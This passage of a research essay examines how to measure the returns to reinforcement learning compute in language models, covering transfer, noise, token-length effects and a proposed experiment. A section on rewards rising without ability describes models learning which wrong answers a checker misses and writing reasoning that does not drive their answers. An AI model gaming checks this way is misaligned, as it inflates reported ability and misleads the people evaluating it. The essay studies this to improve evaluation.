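Identical training therefore doesn't give identical transfer, and Huan's encouraging results may be due as much to Qwen as to RL. The team's theory of strategy choice is consistent with this, because the outcome depends partly on which strategies each model already preferred. A simpler possibility is that the difference comes from earlier training. The Qwen model was a base model, while Gemma had already been through instruction training (the "IT" in its name). Qwen could still gain from learning to answer questions in an orderly way, while Gemma already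 had more of this skill to lose.

Imitation remained riskier than RL. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics after imitating a Qwen model's solutions. Qwen, whose style was presumably closer to the teacher's, got worse on only some of them and beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond.

These results are evidence against the idea that RL on one subject teaches reasoning in general. They are much weaker evidence against Amodei's position, because training on mathematics alone is the RL counterpart of GPT-1, and by his analogy, transfer should be patchy at that stage. Testing his claim requires more varied training. Cheng's team took a small step in that direction with the copy of Qwen that was also trained on coding, though two subjects are still very few. Its coding improved, but the gains did not spread to everything else. Xiaomi's gains with unfamiliar harnesses look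 more favourable to Amodei's claim, though the tasks were of a familiar kind.

None of these tests directly measures learning on the job, either. They compare a model's accuracy on separate questions before and after RL, so they would miss the improvement if RL made a model learn a new job twice as fast but start no better at it. To detect faster learning, researchers would have to give both versions a long session with an unfamiliar tool and compare how much each improves between the first hour and the last.

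## Measuring the return to reinforcement learning compute

Ord, Khatri's team and Epoch AI measure the returns to RL in different ways. Ord reads a slope off a chart, Khatri's team estimates a performance ceiling from a fitted curve, and Epoch AI converts a score into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute. The same run can look very different depending on the measure.

### Slope, ceiling and equivalent compute

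The slope is the number of points of accuracy gained for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If accuracy rises from R₁ to R₂ as compute grows from C₁ to C₂,

points per tenfold increase = (R₂ − R₁) / log₁₀(C₂/C₁)

The slope of score against the logarithm of compute can be calculated from only two scores and the ratio of compute between them. But the slope changes along an S-curve, so it means little unless the two scores are reported with it.

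The change in ceiling compares two fitted curves:

change in ceiling = A_new − A_old

More compute can't raise the ceiling of a fixed recipe, so a change in the ceiling measures the return to changing something else, such as the problem set or the starting model.

Equivalent compute is how much more pretraining or test-time compute would have given the same gain. If S(X) is the score a model reaches with an amount X of that other compute, and the model before RL used X₀,

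equivalent compute = X*/X₀, where S(X*) is the score after RL

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute a conventional model would need to match a reasoning model's score. It fits an S-curve to one model family's scores against pretraining compute, then finds where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 scored as well as the curve predicts for a GPT-4o with about nine times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's central estimate for early reasoning models is that they match models with about 10 times the pretraining compute, although they probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

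Suppose a team runs the same RL recipe on a narrow and a broad set of problems. Both runs start at 20% and follow the S-curve with B = 1. The narrow set gives a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the broad set gives a ceiling of 68% and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. Suppose also that, at these scores, ten times more pretraining adds 12 points and ten times more test-time compute adds 30.

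| | Narrow set | Broad set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 1,000 GPU-hours | 40% | 36% |
| Accuracy at 10,000 GPU-hours | 56.4% | 60% |
| Points per tenfold increase in RL compute | 16.4 | 24 |
| Ceiling | 60% | 68% (8 points higher) |
| Equivalent increase in pretraining compute | 23 times | 100 times |
| Equivalent increase in test-time compute | 3.5 times | 6.3 times |

For the narrow set, a gain of 16.4 points is equivalent to 16.4/12 = 1.37 tenfold increases in pretraining compute, or about 23 times as much. The same gain would take only 3.5 times as much test-time compute, because longer answers help more than extra pretraining in this example. Equivalent compute therefore depends on how well the alternative works as well as on RL. The alternative may also be impossible, since there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

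### A better model or a longer answer

Epoch AI's tenfold figure includes the benefit of longer answers. To separate that benefit from improvement in the model itself, researchers can run the checkpoints from before and after RL at several token limits and plot each checkpoint's accuracy against tokens. The gap between the curves at the same number of tokens is the improvement in the model, and the rise along the post-RL curve is the gain from longer answers.

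Ord did a rough version of this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He compared two Anthropic models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points |
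| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points |

Epoch AI had attributed the gains about equally to training and extended thinking, treating the improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as the effect of training alone. Ord's correction is fair, because even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet.

Ord's split also has a weakness, because it uses only one point for the older model, at a short length. Suppose the older model would have scored 40% with 1,000 tokens and 45% with 30,000, while the newer model scored 46% and 74%. The gap between them would be 6 points at the short length and 29 at the long one. If the older model couldn't make use of 30,000 tokens, then part of what training did was teach the newer model to use them. Detecting this requires a full curve of score against token count for each model.

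Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, drew such curves for Olmo-3-7B, an open model. They also tested the base model with its answers made to start with two fixed tokens: a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". On MATH-500, the base model scored 42%, the version trained with RL 75%, and the base model with the fixed opening 78%. The opening raised the base model's accuracy at every token limit from 1,000 up, and let it match the RL model's accuracy at about half the limit. Some other openings doubled the length of the answers but lowered accuracy, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

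This affects every measure of return that starts from the base model's score. Taking 42% as the starting point would credit RL with 33 points that two tokens can recover. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout that data, "Chicken" became an effective opening too. A fair baseline therefore requires searching for the prompt or opening that works best for the base model.

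Token limits can also make scores understate the trained model's ability, because the model may be stopped in the middle of a solution. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72% using about 6,100 tokens per answer and 53% under a limit of 1,024. Evaluators should therefore make the model answer at the limit or state the limit in advance.

Some training changes raise accuracy without longer answers. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming and plotted accuracy against average answer length at successive RL checkpoints. An earlier RL stage that taught the model to judge whether a solution was correct raised its later accuracy from 33% to 38% at an average length of about 70,000 tokens. A full comparison would have to count the compute used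 in that extra stage. Measuring this with long answers takes a lot of compute. When answers averaged 100,000 tokens, a single training step took 4 hours on 256 A100 chips, or about 1,000 GPU-hours.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, trained the open model Kimi-K2.7 on questions about long professional documents. The share of 100 held-out tasks on which it met every grading criterion rose from 11.0% to 24.5%, while its average output length barely changed, from 9,803 tokens to 9,733. A first round of self-distillation had raised the share only to 13.0%, so most of the gain came with RL.

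Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measure how large a problem a model can handle in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. In one task, models add n whole numbers, and their chance of success falls roughly exponentially as n grows. The decay scale was about 26 numbers for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 364 for a 70-billion-parameter one. They also measured the tokens used in correct answers and found little sign that larger models needed fewer. Taking both measurements on successive RL checkpoints would show whether training let a model solve larger problems, use fewer tokens, or both.

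### How much of a gain is noise

One year of AIME has 30 questions. Suppose a model always solves 70% of all questions of that kind and never solves the rest. The random choice of 30 questions gives its score a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/30), or 8.4 percentage points. More attempts at the same questions don't reduce this error, but a test of 1,000 questions would cut it to 1.4 points. Real models solve some questions only part of the time, so the choice of questions causes a little less error, and the randomness of each attempt adds some.

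Repeated attempts reduce that second part. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 attempts per question on AIME 2024, and scores from repeats of the whole test then had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points. Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions also helps, because the selection of questions is the same for both.

Many published results lack these precautions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between repeats. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. Under standard conditions, RL on small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 brought little or no statistically significant gain. RL-trained models also did much worse on the 2025 AIME, which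 suggests overfitting to the older test. But the newer questions may be harder, so the right comparison is between each RL-trained model's drop and that of its starting model.

The training run itself is random too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

15.7 × (σ/δ)² training runs

where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured σ at about 5 points, which means 16 runs for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Other recipes are far steadier, including ScaleRL, whose three repeats gave similar ceilings. With σ at 1 point, four runs are enough for a 2-point gain. Each study has to measure its own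 σ, because borrowing one could put the number of runs wrong by a factor of 25.

### When the reward rises without the ability

A reward only stands in for the ability that a developer wants. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training pushes on such a stand-in. They let one large reward model play the part of true human judgement, used its ratings to train smaller proxy models, and then trained a language model to please a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. For RL, the true score followed approximately

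true reward = d × (α − β ln d)

where d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. A developer who watched only the proxy would have kept training past the peak.

Answer checkers leave less room for this, but they make mistakes too. If a checker passes a fraction f of wrong solutions, a model with true accuracy R appears to have

measured accuracy = R + f × (1 − R)

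Suppose the model's true accuracy, R, stays at 40% while it learns which errors the tests miss, so that the share of wrong answers that pass, f, rises from 5% to 25%. Measured accuracy then rises 12 points, from 43% to 55%, with no improvement in ability. Evaluators can detect this with a second checker that was not used in training.

In one test, Mehta and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Mini to grade the model's answers both during RL and in the evaluation, so some of the measured gain may reflect the grader's preferences. The average score on the 220 evaluation tasks, which were unlike those used in training, rose from 0.571 to 0.746. Little of that gain came from RL, because the average had already reached 0.742 after self-distillation.

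A model can answer correctly even if its written reasoning didn't affect the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. They tested whether the reasoning affected the answer by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also tested whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow by checking whether a second model reached the same answer from it, with and without seeing the question.

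The first measure fell during RL on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second fell on 17, although RL generally improved accuracy. On 18 tasks, the model's answer was largely fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer directly. Direct answering scored about 5 points higher than reasoning, on average, on tasks that were low on both measures, and 18 points lower on the others.

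A rising score on some of these puzzles therefore doesn't show that the written reasoning has improved. The models were small and the puzzles fairly simple, and a few dozen worked examples before RL largely fixed the problem. The second measure is also lenient, since a flawed argument can point clearly to one answer. A study of reasoning should still include a direct-answer run as a control.

### An experiment to separate the three accounts

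In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether RL makes better use of existing knowledge or teaches new skills depends on the starting model. Qu proposes measuring, before RL begins, how often the model already produces complete solutions and how well it performs each component skill separately.

A small model would be enough for a first test. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, plus 510 million tokens of worked puzzles that demonstrate each operation. They then applied RL to new combinations of those operations. Mixing all the data gave higher accuracy and coverage than separate training stages for the same total compute. The experiment here would keep the stages separate, so its results would apply to staged training.

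An experiment to measure the return to reinforcement learning (RL) compute would start from four pretraining checkpoints, each with its learning rate fully decayed. Every checkpoint would get the same fine-tuning, because *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that fine-tuning removes an early plateau in RL. Every run would use the same RL recipe, with tests after 60, 600 and 6,000 steps. Half the runs would train on two families of puzzles and half on sixteen, with the same number of rollouts. Three random seeds for each combination of checkpoint and puzzle set would make 24 runs.

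Each of the three test sets would have 1,000 problems. The first would resemble the training problems. The second would combine the same operations in new ways but require no more steps than the training problems, because Park and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. The third would be unrelated to the training problems. For example, if the model was trained with RL on arithmetic and logic puzzles, the third set could be the questions about heaps and hash maps from *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, whose answers a program can check exactly.

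For a problem with m steps, accuracy can be written as

R = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_m × c

where each s is the model's accuracy on one step by itself and c measures how well it links the steps. In Yuan's string-function experiment, c was at most 0.31 after RL on single functions. After RL on pairs it was near 0.8, assuming the model still got about 90% of single functions right.

| Test set | Better use of existing knowledge | New skills | General ways of reasoning |
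|---|---|---|---|
| Similar problems | Pass@1 rises, pass@1024 hardly changes | Both rise | Pass@1 rises, with fewer wasted tokens |
| New combinations | Gains where the starting model sometimes succeeds; c stays the same | Problems with no success in 1,024 attempts become reliable; c rises | Gains are larger after sixteen families than after two |
| Unrelated tasks | No gain at equal tokens against a well-prompted base model | No gain unless the tasks share component skills | Gains at equal tokens, larger after sixteen families |

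The accounts also imply different results from more RL. If RL only makes better use of existing knowledge, most of the gain should come by 600 steps, once the model reliably produces the solutions it already had. If RL teaches new skills, pass@1024 on new combinations should keep rising between 600 and 6,000 steps. If it teaches general ways of reasoning, scores on unrelated tasks should rise over the same period.

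The choice of checkpoint matters even more. Under every account, an early checkpoint that lacks the component skills should gain little, and a late one that already solves the combinations should gain in pass@1. The first two accounts differ most for a checkpoint that has the separate skills but never completes a combination. Qu found that RL can fail from such a checkpoint, and that a modest amount of training on worked combinations can fix this. The shared fine-tuning should therefore include some worked combinations that appear in none of the tests. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, less than a tenth of the combined examples was enough for a model that had already learned the separate skills.

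Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter chess model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. If time grows in proportion to steps and parameters, each 6,000-step run here would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, and all 24 would take about 29,000. Testing with 1,024 attempts at each of 3,000 problems would take about 300 GPU-hours per round at the same rate, or about 23,000 for 76 rounds. The total is roughly 52,000 GPU-hours, about half that of the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, and would cost $104,000 at $2 an hour. Puzzle solutions longer than the chess traces would raise the cost.

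With three seeds and a σ of 1 point, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 2.3 points. That should be enough, since changes in c can move accuracy by tens of points. The main doubt is whether a 124-million-parameter model behaves like a large one. Repeating the experiment at 8 billion parameters from only the most informative checkpoint, with both sets of puzzles and three seeds, would take about 96,000 GPU-hours if each run were as long as a typical ScaleRL run.

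### What a company could publish

Ord points out that people inside AI companies could easily separate the gain at equal answer length from the gain from longer answers. They can compare checkpoints from a single run, while outsiders have to compare released models, which also differ in their pretraining and data.

A company could publish accuracy at several token limits for four training checkpoints, including the one just before RL. It could plot accuracy against relative compute, with the first RL checkpoint set to 1, and separately report RL's final share of total training compute. The chart should mark any change of recipe, answer limit or base model, as Microsoft's did for some of its changes. The tests should include problems written after training ended and a kind of task that the company didn't train on. The company should also report the number of questions and repeats for each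 test.

With four checkpoints, four token limits and three test sets, a company would disclose 48 accuracies with their error margins. Competitors would learn how much the model gains from RL, but not the training problems, the reward or the loss. A company may want to keep those gains private too, although Xiaomi has already published a curve in dollars.
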